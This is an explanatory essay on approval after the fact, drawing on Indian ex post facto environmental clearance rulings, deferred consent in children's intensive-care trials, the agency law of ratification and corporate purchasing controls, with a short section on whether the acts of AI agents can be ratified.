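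On 16 May 2025 two Supreme Court judges, Abhay Oka and Ujjal Bhuyan, struck down both schemes and barred the government from creating another. According to Mongabay-India, they also ordered the demolition of offending projects that hadn't already obtained a late clearance. A developers' association asked the court to reconsider, and on 18 November a three-judge bench recalled the ruling by two to one.

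Chief Justice B.R. Gavai, in the majority, pointed to public projects worth about ₹20,000 crore (200 billion rupees), including a 962-bed hospital in Odisha and an airport in Karnataka. He asked whether demolishing them and letting the money go "in the dustbin" could be in the public interest.

Gavai's better argument, which doesn't depend on sunk costs, was that these projects were eligible for clearance. Suppose a hospital cost ₹1,000 crore to build and would cost ₹50 crore to demolish. If officials would then permit the same hospital on the same site, the public would pay another ₹1,050 crore to end up where it started. Such a building has a negative salvage value but is worth a lot as a hospital. He also thought the penalties were heavy enough to deter other developers.

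This argument works only for projects that would have got clearance if the developer had asked in time. The British Treasury applies the same test to late spending requests. Clearance isn't automatic, and officials can't easily tell whether a finished building would have got it. They can't study a forest that has been cut down, and residents at a public hearing can't usefully suggest a different site. Gulnar Mistry, a lawyer in Bombay, argues in Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti Review* (2025) that an assessment at this stage can only limit the damage. She adds that Gavai based his argument on public hospitals and airports but didn't confine his ruling to them, so private developers benefited too.

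The more damage a developer does before applying for permission, the stronger its case for carrying on can become. A mine that would destroy a valuable forest might fail an honest assessment beforehand. Once the miners have cut down the forest, refusing permission won't bring it back, and the harm still to come may be small enough to accept.

Bhuyan, who had helped decide the May ruling, dissented. Making polluters pay, he wrote, is "only a principle of reparation", and can't replace a rule meant to prevent the damage. He noted that the ministry responsible for clearances hadn't contested the May ruling, and that the association's members had asked for clearance long after the six months were over. He argued that the court could have dealt with individual hardship, such as the hospital's, by changing or clarifying one paragraph of the May ruling and leaving the rest alone.

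That was a strong reply to the majority, since a few deserving buildings don't justify reopening a general rule. But the majority also had a legal reason to reopen it. Earlier Supreme Court judgments had allowed some late clearances, and Gavai thought the May ruling had not dealt with those judgments properly. The recall also did not give either scheme final approval. K. Vinod Chandran, the other judge in the majority, agreed to reopen the case but did not decide whether the schemes were lawful.

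Three different judges settled the question on 29 July 2026, holding that prior environmental clearance is mandatory and that paying a penalty doesn't make up for building without it. SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance* explains that the earlier position must usually be restored, which can mean closing the project, demolishing it and making the developer pay to repair the land.

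The judges upheld the 2017 amnesty because it covered only projects already in breach on the day the government issued it, and because the government had consulted the public and used its formal rule-making powers. They struck down the 2021 memorandum because it was an internal instruction, which couldn't override the 2006 rules, and because it let developers start first and seek approval later in return for a compensation payment fixed in advance.

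But the judges struck it down only for the future. Clearances the ministry had already given under either scheme remain valid unless somebody challenges them on other grounds, and officials will keep processing applications that were already pending. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III*, the judges' main reason was much like Gavai's, but it concerned the environment instead of money. They thought that demolishing and rebuilding these projects would do more environmental harm than it prevented.

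### Weakness or proportion?

Indian judges had done this before. In 2017 the Supreme Court rejected late clearance for mines, but let the owners resume mining once they had obtained clearance and paid compensation. In 2020 it struck down another scheme for late approvals, but let the factories that had used it stay open. Both times the court restored the rule for future projects and left most of what people had already built. Similarly, the American government often won the legal argument against a merger but left much of the merged company intact.

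Down To Earth's *SC's decision to recall Vanashakti judgement risks making prior environmental clearance optional* warned after the November ruling that this kind of forgiveness encourages more breaches. The magazine's *A weak legal foundation* (2026) objects to the final judgment, arguing that lawmakers had already balanced the economy against the environment and that the judges' job was to enforce that balance.

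The history of the amnesty supports the first of these complaints. Projects started after March 2017 didn't qualify for the 2017 scheme, so by itself it rewarded only people who had already broken the rule. But a developer who broke the rule in 2018, guessing that the government would forgive him too, was proved right three years later. Repeated one-time amnesties can lead people to expect forgiveness, just as a permanent amnesty would. The July judges left room for another one-time amnesty, as long as the government uses its formal powers and keeps the scheme narrow, and the Supreme Court can still grant late clearance in exceptional cases.

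But demolition is a blunt way to deter people. It punishes patients for a hospital builder's failure to apply, and if the building would have got permission anyway, demolishing it does nothing for the forest. The applicants could also say that they had used a procedure the ministry had set up, and that the courts had repeatedly changed their minds about it over more than two years.

A court can let a project stand without letting the developer profit from starting early. In the 2017 mining case, the judges made the owners pay compensation equal to the full value of what they had illegally dug up. An owner who expects that has little to gain from starting early, even if he knows he will keep the mine. In the 2020 case, each factory paid a flat ₹10 crore. Suppose a factory earns ₹2 crore a month and opens a year before it could have got clearance. It makes ₹24 crore from the head start, pays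 ₹10 crore and ends up ₹14 crore ahead of a competitor who waited. Letting both projects continue may well have been proportionate, but the flat payment was a weak deterrent, at least for any factory that earned more than ₹10 crore by not waiting.

The July judgment is easiest to defend for useful, finished buildings that the ministry had already cleared. It is harder to defend for private developers whose applications were still pending, since nobody had told them their projects could stay. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* notes that the judges criticised the 2021 memorandum for treating offenders much like people who had obeyed the law, then did something similar for everyone who had already applied. Demolishing every unfinished project would have been excessive, but the judges could have let the useful ones continue and required their owners to give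 up whatever they had earned by starting early.

Such payments don't work well against the state, which owned the hospital and the airport. When one public body compensates another, taxpayers bear the cost and the official who skipped the application loses nothing. The July judges said that future amnesties must subject the responsible officials to discipline and personal liability. Patients would then keep their hospital while the officials were penalized, just as a company can keep the machine and dock the manager's bonus.

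## Are completed actions refused less often than proposed ones?

Researchers have to compare how often people refuse requests made before an action with how often they refuse requests made after one, because no board votes on the same purchase both before and after it is made. The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from medical trials, because hospitals have to ask for consent and record the answers.

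### Parents in intensive care

Doctors normally need consent before including a patient in a trial. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, so some countries allow deferred consent, in which staff begin the trial treatment and ask for permission once the patient is stable. The United Kingdom has allowed this for children since 2008, and CATCH was the first trial there to use it for them.

*Impregnated central venous catheters for prevention of bloodstream infection in children* (Gilbert, Mok and colleagues, 2016) reports the CATCH trial of central venous catheters, the thin tubes through which intensive care staff give medicines straight into a vein. Staff opened a sealed envelope to find out whether to use a plain catheter, one coated with antibiotics or one coated with heparin, which prevents clots. If the child was having planned surgery, staff asked the parents for consent before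 the operation. In emergencies they put the catheter in first and asked the parents later, usually within two days.

Families withheld consent to a trial about half as often when asked after an emergency as when asked before planned surgery, according to *Deferred Consent for Randomized Controlled Trials in Emergency Care Settings* (Harron, Woolfall and colleagues, 2015). Staff at nine hospitals asked 641 families before planned surgery, and 200 (31%) withheld consent. Of the 1,178 families that staff approached after an emergency, 194 (16%) withheld it.

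The 84% emergency rate leaves out another 180 families whom staff never approached, mostly because the child had gone home early or moved to another hospital. Counting them as not consenting lowers the rate to 72% and almost eliminates the gap, but 84% is the better figure because those parents never had the chance to refuse.

The bigger problem is that the two groups of parents answered different questions. After an emergency, parents couldn't refuse the catheter, because it was already in their child. Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2015) point out in *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent (deferred consent)* that the system in effect waives consent to the treatment itself. Parents could still stop the researchers from using their child's data, following the child through hospital records and taking an extra half millilitre of blood whenever doctors tested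 for infection. If they refused, staff had to destroy any research samples already taken.

Parents of children having planned surgery were deciding about all of that and also about whether the catheter should be chosen at random, by envelope. An unbiased parent might dislike the random choice but have no objection to sharing data once the catheter was in. A parent asked at that point was in the position the June board would be in if it could no longer return the machine and had to decide only whether the manager might publish a report on how well it ran.

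### Closer comparisons

*Comparison of Consent Models in a Randomized Trial of Corticosteroids* (Menon, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2017) compared asking for consent beforehand with asking afterwards within a single emergency trial. Seven Canadian intensive care units were testing a steroid against a placebo in children with suspected septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When staff asked afterwards, 35 of 42 families (83%) agreed, compared with 15 of 26 (58%) when staff asked first.

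This is better evidence than CATCH, because all the children were emergency cases in the same trial. But there were only 68 families, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from a few percentage points to nearly 50. Staff also didn't choose at random which families to ask beforehand. Only five of the seven hospitals' ethics boards approved deferred consent, and the hospitals had different criteria for using it. A family's hospital therefore affected when staff asked, and may also have affected the answer.

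*Making Co-Enrolment Feasible for Randomised Controlled Trials in Paediatric Intensive Care*, by Harron, Lee and colleagues (2012), has figures for 35 families who were eligible for two trials at the same unit. One was CATCH. The other, CHiP, tested tight control of blood sugar with insulin, and staff had to get consent for it before starting. Twelve of the families agreed only to CATCH, where the catheter was already in, and just one agreed only to CHiP. (Seventeen agreed to both and five to neither, including three who had ruled out all research before staff could mention CATCH.)

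The same families faced both decisions, so the gap can't be due to one group being more trusting than the other. But it could easily be due to differences between the trials: CHiP was riskier and might change a child's treatment, whereas CATCH parents were agreeing mainly to data collection. The nurses also noticed that some parents found the decision too burdensome and would have preferred the medical team to make it for them. Such parents may be relieved to find that someone has already decided. A director who dreads choosing between machine tools might feel the same relief when a manager has already bought one.

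Across many trials the pattern is much weaker. O'Hearn reviewed 48 trials in *Consent models in Canadian critical care randomized controlled trials*. In children's trials that always asked for consent beforehand, between 43% and 94% of families consented. In those that also allowed another arrangement, such as deferred consent, the range was 74% to 87%. The highest rate therefore came from a trial that asked every family first. What a trial involves and how staff explain it probably matter at least as much as when they ask.

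### What the parents thought

Woolfall's team surveyed 275 CATCH parents and interviewed 20 families. About half of those interviewed had been surprised that staff could act before asking for consent, or shocked that they had. One mother whose child's surgery was planned said of deferred consent, "I think it takes away your power as a parent". A bereaved mother wondered what the staff would have done if she had said no.

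These feelings mostly passed once someone explained why there had been no time to ask, and none of the parents interviewed described lasting anger. In the survey, nobody in either group was dissatisfied with the consent process. After emergencies, 92% of parents agreed that the decision had been their own, compared with 95% of parents whom staff had asked before surgery.

The survey probably overstates how content parents were, because just over half of those surveyed were invited by post, and the researchers posted invitations only to people who had already consented to CATCH. *Patient and proxies’ attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials* has the same weakness. It reports that 20 of 23 people in Dutch stroke trials found deferred consent acceptable, but all 23 had given it. CATCH staff didn't recall any parents reacting badly at first, although several parents said they had,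 so principals may have objections that they don't voice.

Parents often decided quickly. One described signing within about ten minutes, and another called it one of the easiest decisions of those 48 hours. Some hadn't understood what they were approving, including at least one father who thought the catheter was for urine. Parents with a critically ill child had good reason not to spend long on a question about data, though this does look a little like rubber-stamping. Many said they would feel differently about a new drug or a real change in treatment.

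At three of the four hospitals where Woolfall's team held group discussions with staff, some nurses had declined to take the extra blood before parents agreed, even though the trial's rules allowed it. They thought that taking blood for research without asking would damage the parents' trust.

### Buying without authority

In the American government's purchasing rules, an "unauthorized commitment" is a deal that an employee had no authority to make. Suppose an engineer at a federal agency orders a generator repair without authority, and the contractor does the work and sends a bill. The agency then has to decide whether to ratify the order.

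FAR lets a senior official ratify only if several conditions hold. The government must have accepted the goods or services, or otherwise stand to benefit from the contractor's work. The contract must be one an authorised officer could properly have made. A contracting officer must find the price fair and reasonable and recommend payment, usually with a lawyer's agreement. The agency must have the money now and must have had it when the engineer placed the order. The agency can also add its own limits.

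Two of these conditions concern the earlier date, as the British Treasury's rule does. But the Treasury asks whether it would have agreed to the spending, while the American test is whether an officer could properly have signed the contract and whether the money was there. An agency can often afford a lawful, fairly priced generator repair that it would still have refused because it was about to replace the generator. The American rule seems to let an official ratify that repair.

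An inspector general, who audits an agency from the inside, could count how many of these requests officials approve, but the count could mislead. A contracting officer and usually a lawyer examine each request before the senior official decides, so the weakest may never reach that official. A refusal also doesn't necessarily leave the contractor unpaid, because cases that officials can't ratify may go to a separate claims procedure. The natural comparison is with purchases that staff proposed in advance, but a contracting officer may have discouraged many of those over the phone without recording a refusal.

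### Why the raw rates mislead

Planning permission shows how misleading a simple comparison of refusal rates can be. In England, people who build an extension without permission can apply for it afterwards. If the council refuses, it can order them to take the extension down.

Imagine a council that approves 95% of small extensions and 50% of large ones, whether or not they are already built. It gets 1,000 applications for proposed extensions, half of them large, and approves 725. It also gets 100 applications for completed extensions. Most of these come from people who built first because they were sure they would get permission, so 80 are for small extensions and 20 for large ones. The council approves 86 of them. Its approval rate is 86% for completed extensions and about 73% for proposed ones, even though it applies the same standards to both.

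The error can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that the council really is more lenient toward finished work, approving every small extension and 60% of large ones once they are built, but that most people who build first do so because they expect a refusal.

| | Ordinary applications | Approved | Late applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small extensions | 500 | 475 (95%) | 10 | 10 (100%) |
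| Large extensions | 500 | 250 (50%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 725 (73%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |

The council now looks stricter about completed work, although for both kinds of extension it is more lenient when the work is already done. Comparing applications of similar size would correct this. With real applications, that may not be enough, because the applicant may know things that no record contains, such as how the neighbours are likely to react.

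The hospital figures have similar problems. Great Ormond Street Hospital supplied 335 of the 984 emergency consents in CATCH but only 27 of the 501 for planned surgery, according to the trial's full report, Harron (2016). If its staff were unusually good at explaining research, that would raise the rate for consent sought afterwards but barely change the rate for consent sought in advance. Refusal rates can vary widely between hospitals. *‘The Words Will Pass with the Blowing Wind’*, on a trial of emergency fluids for children in Africa, reports that parents refused in 36% of eligible cases at one hospital and 4% at another. The first mostly got full consent in advance, while the second more often took a brief spoken agreement and asked for full consent later. Parents at the second hospital could also refuse before treatment, so the order of events may not explain the difference.

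A principal who is asked late may also know the outcome. When CATCH staff had an opportunity to ask for consent, they obtained it for about 78% of the children who survived and 62% of those who died. Grieving parents may have been less willing to consent, but staff were also reluctant to approach them, and one doctor sometimes decided not to send the letter.

British law makes it particularly hard to compare families asked for consent beforehand with similar families asked afterwards. Researchers can defer consent only if the patient needs treatment urgently, the trial requires urgent action, asking first isn't reasonably practicable, and an ethics committee has approved the procedure. Staff can therefore ask families afterwards only when they couldn't reasonably have asked them first.

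Even so, in CATCH, the Canadian trial and the unit that ran CHiP, people accepted the completed action more often than the proposed one. Fait accompli pressure would produce this pattern, and laboratory evidence on sunk costs and defaults makes it likely that the pressure has some effect. But the smaller request in CATCH could explain much of that trial's gap, and the Canadian trial is too small to show how much would remain without that difference.

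### An experiment that could settle it

A good test would randomly assign whether the principal hears about an action before or after it happens. A large company could do this with routine purchases. Managers would submit their requests as usual, and a computer would place a random half of the orders immediately and hold the rest, so managers couldn't choose which purchases to make early. Two weeks later, the approver would receive the same form for every request, with a line saying whether the goods had arrived. Nobody would have used the goods yet, so the approver would know equally little about how well they worked in both cases.

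The company should first run the test with suppliers who take goods back for a full refund and pay for collection. An unbiased approver would then keep exactly the purchases he would have approved in advance. If he refused 20% of the proposed purchases but only 10% of the delivered ones, the cost of returning goods couldn't explain the difference. Independent reviewers could estimate each item's worth to the company to check whether the extra approvals went to bad purchases.

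Further lotteries could separate the pressures. The company could add a nonrefundable delivery charge and see whether approvers send less back, which would point to sunk costs. It could vary whether goods stay or go back if the approver doesn't reply, to test the effect of the default. It could hide the manager's name on some forms to see whether approvers were trying to spare his feelings. The company could also reduce the refund and see whether approvers kept only the additional items that were now worth keeping.

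The company would need about 200 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 20% to 10%, and more if a few approvers handled them all. Board votes would suit this comparison poorly. Directors in the Israeli companies opposed management, wholly or partly, in only 2.4% of decisions, so detecting a fall to 1.2% would take about 1,900 votes in each group.

If approvers know that a computer placed the order by lottery, they have no reason to resent the manager, and sending the goods back doesn't accuse him of anything. In a real case, approvers might refuse the order out of strong resentment or approve it out of strong reluctance to accuse him. The company could let approvers believe that the manager had acted alone, but that would deceive them about a colleague. It would be fairer to tell them about the lottery and accept that the result leaves out any effect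 of the manager's disobedience.

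## When does the law treat later approval as real consent?

Courts usually count a principal's later approval of an action even if it was reluctant, and they don't consider whether he would have approved the action in advance. For example, if directors vote to keep a machine that was bought without their approval, they ratify the purchase, even if they all vote yes only because the money is already spent.

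DeMott describes the rules on ratification as a compromise between protecting the principal from deals he hasn't agreed to and being fair to the outsider who dealt with the agent. Fairness is a concern because the principal's power to wait and see works like a free option. Countries balance these aims differently. Suppose a manager signs a purchase without authority. In England, the seller can't back out while the board is deciding, because its approval would take effect from the day the manager signed. American law lets the seller withdraw at any time before the board approves. Dutch law also lets him withdraw, but perhaps not if he only wants a better price from somebody else.

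### What the principal has to know

To ratify an action, a principal must know all the important facts about it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If the manager hides that the machine needs a £60,000 repair, the board's vote to keep it doesn't ratify the purchase. But the vote may still count as ratification if the directors knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, even if they refused to look.

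The principal must also approve something specific. According to DeMott, an open-ended statement, such as "whatever he has signed is fine", isn't enough.

These requirements helped George Siener, who was hurt in a car accident. His lawyer settled his claim with the other driver's insurer for $25,000 without telling him, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. Siener applied to a Colorado fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and it paid him $25,000. About a year later he revived his lawsuit against the driver. The trial judge dismissed it, reasoning that Siener had ratified the settlement by accepting the fund's payment.

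In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), the Colorado Court of Appeals reversed that decision. Siener could have ratified the settlement only if he understood that taking the money meant accepting the settlement, or that he was free to reject it. He had no lawyer when he applied to the fund, and he had written on the form that he never agreed to settle for $25,000. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to determine what Siener had known. It also required him to put the $25,000 into a separate account if he went on suing, and the insurer would get the money if he lost.

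A principal usually can't approve only the attractive part of a deal. In a 1971 California case, a lawyer settled his client's claim without her permission, and somebody forged her signature on the cheque. The California Supreme Court held that by suing the insurer on the settlement, she had ratified it, including her lawyer's receipt of the money. Similarly, if a manager makes false promises to get a seller to sign, a board that ratifies the purchase becomes responsible for those promises too. DeMott notes an exception in Dutch law, under which the outsider may have to accept partial approval if that would reduce his losses.

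These safeguards protect principals from ignorance much better than from pressure. A board that has read a complete and honest report can still find it painful to write off £500,000. Siener's case comes closest to addressing the pressure, since some people probably approve completed actions because they assume it is too late to object. But the board knows it can object, and finds it difficult because objecting is expensive.

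### When doing nothing counts as approval

DeMott explains that a principal's silence alone doesn't ratify a deal, even when the principal knows all the facts. But silence can count as ratification if the outsider has good reason to take it as approval, for example because the principal has always objected promptly in the past. Keeping the benefits of the deal can also count as ratification. South African courts are especially cautious and find ratification only when no other reading of the principal's conduct is reasonable.

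American courts can be less patient with principals who stay silent. A model jury instruction in North Carolina, the UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2019), treats silence as ratification when the principal is waiting to see whether the deal is profitable. The California Supreme Court held that a bank had in effect assented to its agent's acts because it had known about the resulting payments for more than a year without objecting.

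Courts sometimes treat a two-month delay in objecting as approval. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2001) discusses two landowners, Hallock and Phillips, who sued New York State for taking their land. Their lawyer settled the case in a way they had told him not to. Phillips was at the settlement conference and said nothing, and Hallock waited two months to complain. The court held Hallock to the settlement. Rasmusen, an economist, thinks cases like this make sense if the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most easily. A client who knows what his lawyer has done can object with a phone call, whereas the other side would have to check every lawyer's instructions.

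This sensibly protects outsiders, but it adds to the pressure on principals. Directors who put off deciding about the machine until December may think they can still refuse the purchase. If the factory uses the machine in the meantime, a court could decide that they have already approved it. A board that wants to remain free to refuse should quickly tell the seller so and leave the machine switched off.

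Joyce Rakestraw waited three years to challenge a loan secured on her property with a forged signature. In early 1965 she planned to borrow $40,000 against the property, in Woodside, California, to finance a supermarket, but the loan fell through and she withdrew her consent to using the property. Her husband William then forged her signature on a $75,000 loan. There was evidence that his friend Sherwood Rodrigues persuaded a notary to certify the forgery by claiming to have seen her sign. The lender deducted $15,000 in advance for interest and paid out $60,000, most of which went toward the supermarket's debts.

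She discovered the forgery within days. A lawyer advised her to report it to the trustee named in the loan documents, but she didn't. She told people that the supermarket was hers because her property had financed it, and she demanded shares in the company. Later she went to the shop every day. The company repaid $36,250 of the loan, and paid $3,612.50 in tax on her property and about $1,000 towards an older loan of hers. By 1968 the business and the marriage had failed, and the lender sued. She paid the remaining $38,750 and claimed against her husband and Rodrigues. The jury apparently subtracted $8,750 for the benefits she had received, and awarded her $30,000.

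The California Supreme Court's *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972) cancelled the award against Rodrigues, holding that she had ratified the forgery and so released him. She argued that she'd had no real choice, because the money had already gone when she found out. The judges replied that she didn't need to pay it back. A forged signature didn't bind her, so she had only to tell the lender. (William had appealed too, but he never filed his opening brief and the court dismissed his appeal.)

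The judges had a point about the money. She would presumably have claimed a share of the supermarket if it had thrived, and she went to court only after it failed. But she had refused in advance to put up her property for a loan, then lived with a larger one once it existed, as one would expect under fait accompli pressure. Reporting the forgery would have meant accusing her husband of a crime and perhaps sinking the business that paid his wages. The judges gave these pressures no weight. It was enough for them that she knew the facts and could legally have refused.

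### Accepting the deal without excusing the agent

Courts treat a principal differently if refusing would only have left him with a bigger loss. Sidney Smith was president of a California company that made vinegar and pickles. His directors let him give one customer up to $15,000 of credit in return for promissory notes. When the customer ran short of cash, Smith gave it his company's money to pay off the old notes and took new ones for the same amounts. He charged the customer a 1% commission for this, and sometimes a bonus. He told the directors that the customer was paying promptly. Then the customer went bankrupt, and the directors discovered that Smith had accepted $60,000 of its notes.

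The pickle company filed a claim in the bankruptcy, recovered part of the money, and sued Smith's estate for the rest. The estate's lawyers argued that by claiming on the notes, the company had ratified the loans and excused Smith. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Pac. Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith* (1907). The company had ratified the loans as far as the customer was concerned, but it had no choice, since it couldn't cancel the sales. It also had a duty to collect as much as it could, to establish how much Smith owed.

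The judges gave the example of an agent told to sell wheat for at least a dollar a bushel. He sells it for fifty cents to an honest buyer who can't have known about the limit. The owner has to accept the sale, but he can take the fifty cents and still claim the other fifty from the agent.

Section 4.02 of the Restatement made this a general rule. A principal who ratifies to avoid a loss doesn't thereby release the agent. In the Restatement's simplified version of the pickle case, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy and can still sue the agent. This agent doesn't even appear to have authority, so the rule also covers principals who don't have to honour a contract.

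Accepting the deal is therefore a separate decision from excusing the manager. If the seller of the machine offers only £300,000, the board can keep the machine as the less bad option and still claim its £80,000 loss from the manager.

The separation matters most when the agent has made his own action hard to undo, like the manager who bolts the machine to the floor and so cuts the seller's offer from £450,000 to £300,000. If keeping the machine automatically excused him, he would have got himself off the hook by leaving the board no sensible alternative. Under the loss-avoidance rule he still owes £80,000. (If the board could have had £450,000 and kept the machine out of habit, it might struggle to collect more than £50,000, because the other £30,000 would be its own fault.)

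If anything, the rule makes approval easier, since the directors can keep the machine without giving up their claim. It mainly reduces what an agent can gain by acting first, and only if the agent can pay. Rasmusen assumes that agents usually can't, or have put their money out of reach. Directors who were reluctant to return the machine may also be reluctant to sue a colleague.

French and Belgian law let a principal approve a deal and keep the right to sue the agent, even if he was free to refuse the deal, but he must expressly reserve that right when he approves. English law similarly allows a principal to ratify for one purpose and not another.

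In January 2026, in *Chong v. Mardirossian Akaragian LLP*, a California appeal court took a rather strict view of how much freedom a principal needs before his approval excuses the agent. Christopher Chong had parked in the fast lane of a freeway and fallen asleep when a truck hit his car, leaving him paralysed and with a severe brain injury. In May 2022 his lawyers settled his claim for $6,015,000 without his specific permission. His family wanted the insurers who had paid for his care to reduce their claims on the money first. He dismissed the firm that summer, but in August, three days before the trial was due, he accepted the settlement, saying he had "no choice".

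The firm then asked for its 45% fee, about $2.7 million. Chong argued that he had acted under pressure and so hadn't truly ratified the settlement. The court disagreed, because he could have rejected the settlement and gone to trial, and he wasn't accepting it to limit a loss, since it had brought him more than $6 million. Ratification is retroactive, so the law treated the firm as having won an authorised settlement in May, before Chong dismissed the firm. It was therefore entitled to the full fee instead of just the reasonable value of its work.

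The result seems fair on these facts. Chong had only about a 20% chance of winning, so going to trial would have been better than settling only if a win was likely to bring in more than $30 million. His family also got much of what it had wanted, since the insurers later accepted about $580,000 for claims of about $4.6 million. But the same reasoning could be unfair to other clients. Someone with a strong claim worth $10 million, whose lawyer settles it for $6 million, has also made a "gain". The court said that even if a lost chance of a bigger award counted as a loss, the client would have caused it himself by not rejecting the settlement. It treated the legal right to refuse as enough, although refusing a settlement just before a trial can be very hard.

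### What no answer means

An outsider who doesn't know whether the principal will approve a contract can sometimes force a decision. In Germany, according to DeMott, the outsider can ask the principal whether he approves, and the law treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. The principal can't change his mind afterwards. Dutch law has a similar procedure with a reasonable period instead of a fixed one, as do the UNIDROIT rules, which appear in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*.

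An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code by a group of scholars, instead treated a principal who didn't answer such a request in time as having approved the contract. A later version went back to treating silence as a refusal.

The German rule is better for a principal under pressure because silence means no contract, as it did before the agent acted. If the directors are too busy or too embarrassed to discuss the machine, the company has not bought it. Under the abandoned European rule, the same two weeks of silence would have committed the company to the purchase. However, the German two-week period starts only if the seller asks the board for a decision, and a seller who suspects that the board is moving towards approval may prefer not to ask. The procedure also does not help a company that must honour the contract anyway because its manager appeared to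 have authority. England, Scotland and South Africa only require the principal to ratify within a reasonable time. Belgium sets no time limit, though a long silence there can count as approval.

Sellers sometimes create a fait accompli by posting someone a book he never ordered and enclosing a bill, hoping he will find it easier to pay than to send the book back. The recipient faces a choice similar to a principal's, although nobody has acted on his behalf. Since 1970, American federal law has let people who receive unordered goods by post treat them as a gift, and has banned the sender from billing them. Britain's Unsolicited Goods and Services Act 1971 originally made recipients wait six months before the goods became theirs, or 30 days if they wrote to the sender. Later regulations removed the wait for consumers. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer's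 silence does not count as consent.

Under these laws, keeping the goods and staying silent don't count as approval, so the recipient can keep the book, read it and ignore every letter about it without owing anything. The sender loses the book, so he gains nothing by acting first. The same rule would be unfair to the machine's seller, who had an order from a manager he had reason to trust. It works for unordered goods because the sender, who created the problem, bears the loss.

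### Can anyone ratify what a program did?

A principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was an agent or claimed to be one. In a case described in a 2018 American Law Institute news item, a claimant argued that five companies had ratified an unlawful text message sent by a separate marketing firm. The court held that four of them couldn't have ratified it, because the firm was not their agent and hadn't claimed to be. The fifth did have an agency relationship with the firm, but it didn't know about the breach and had no reason to investigate.

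A program has trouble meeting this requirement because, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent must be a person and consent to the role. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software doesn't agree to anything, and Kleinberger's agency law textbook (2011) states that a computer program cannot be an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the apparent consensus, though it cites scholars who disagree. It also suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

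The judges in Rakestraw's case noted that Rodrigues probably wasn't her agent when he helped with the forgery, and that she made him one retroactively by ratifying it. That doesn't solve the problem for a program because, unlike Rodrigues, it isn't a person who can owe money.

The Restatement, as quoted in the JOLT Digest, instead regards programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, when a company's AI agent orders a machine, the company itself has placed the order, much as if an employee had typed it into a website, so there is nothing to ratify. This could leave the company worse off, because it couldn't argue that the program exceeded its authority, as it could with a manager who had no right to sign. It would have to rely on other rules, such as those on contracts made by mistake.

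American judges recently took a similar view in Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping software, an AI agent that visits websites and carries out tasks for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court ruled for Perplexity in August because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". But internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* describes the decision as narrow. The decision interprets laws on computer access, and the users had sent the software to Amazon on purpose. It doesn't settle who has to pay when an AI agent buys something its user told it not to.

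Some lawyers expect ratification to apply anyway. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* argues that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an AI agent's unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. Courts may well reach that result, whether or not they call it ratification, because a customer who knowingly keeps and uses goods from a mistaken order appears to have accepted them. The loss-avoidance rule is harder to apply to AI agents. A company can accept a bad deal and still claim £80,000 from its manager, but it can't claim anything from a program. It might sue the developer, if their contract allows that.

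The choice of theory can also affect when an agreement starts. In April 2026, according to Thoughtworks, Andon Labs gave an AI agent a shop lease in San Francisco, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. The agent hired staff, and a human later "ratified" the hiring. A worker hired this way might start on Monday and get the human's approval on Friday. If that approval is ratification, the company becomes her employer from Monday, but it could have refused. If the program was merely the company's tool, the company may have employed her since Monday whether or not anyone approved. If the program could neither make an agreement for the company to ratify nor serve as its tool, the approval creates a new contract that starts on Friday, and she needs some other legal basis for her first four days' pay.

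## How do companies handle deals done before approval?

Most companies deal with unauthorised purchases without going to court. They start with a written list of who may sign for what. A supervisor might be able to commit the company to £5,000, a department head to £100,000 and the chief executive to £1 million, with anything larger going to the board. A manager with a £100,000 limit could try to buy a £500,000 machine in five parts, so a sensible list applies the limit to the whole purchase, not to each invoice.

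Purchase orders help enforce the list. A company sends this document to a supplier before delivery, and only after the right person has approved the purchase. When the invoice arrives, a clerk compares it with the order and the delivery record. But if the manager creates the order after the goods have arrived, he will probably copy the figures from the invoice. The documents will then match, so the comparison can't catch even an inflated price.

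Auditors can find late purchase orders by looking for ones dated after the invoice, although some will be for emergency repairs. Many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, have a rule of "no purchase order, no pay". Suppliers who know the rule ask for an order number before they deliver anything, so they check the manager's authority on the company's behalf. The rule could leave a supplier unpaid despite having done nothing wrong, although the company may have to pay anyway if the manager appeared to have authority.

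Other methods put the burden on the manager. A company can make him explain each late order in writing to somebody more senior than the person who would have approved it on time, and take away his right to buy if the late orders continue. Escalation works only while late orders are rare, because a finance director who gets thirty explanations a week will soon sign them without reading them.

### A limit at a software company

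*In re Anaplan, Inc. Stockholders Litigation* (Cook, 2024) describes how an alleged breach of a spending limit became very expensive. Cook is a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in disputes between companies, their directors and their shareholders. Most of the largest American companies are registered in Delaware.

In March 2022 the private equity firm Thoma Bravo agreed to buy Anaplan, a software company, for about $10.7 billion. Until the sale closed, Anaplan needed Thoma Bravo's written consent before awarding executives more than $20 million in new shares. On 4 April a committee of Anaplan's board approved about $22 million for them without that consent. Anaplan then asked Thoma Bravo to accept the extra $2 million, and Thoma Bravo agreed four days later.

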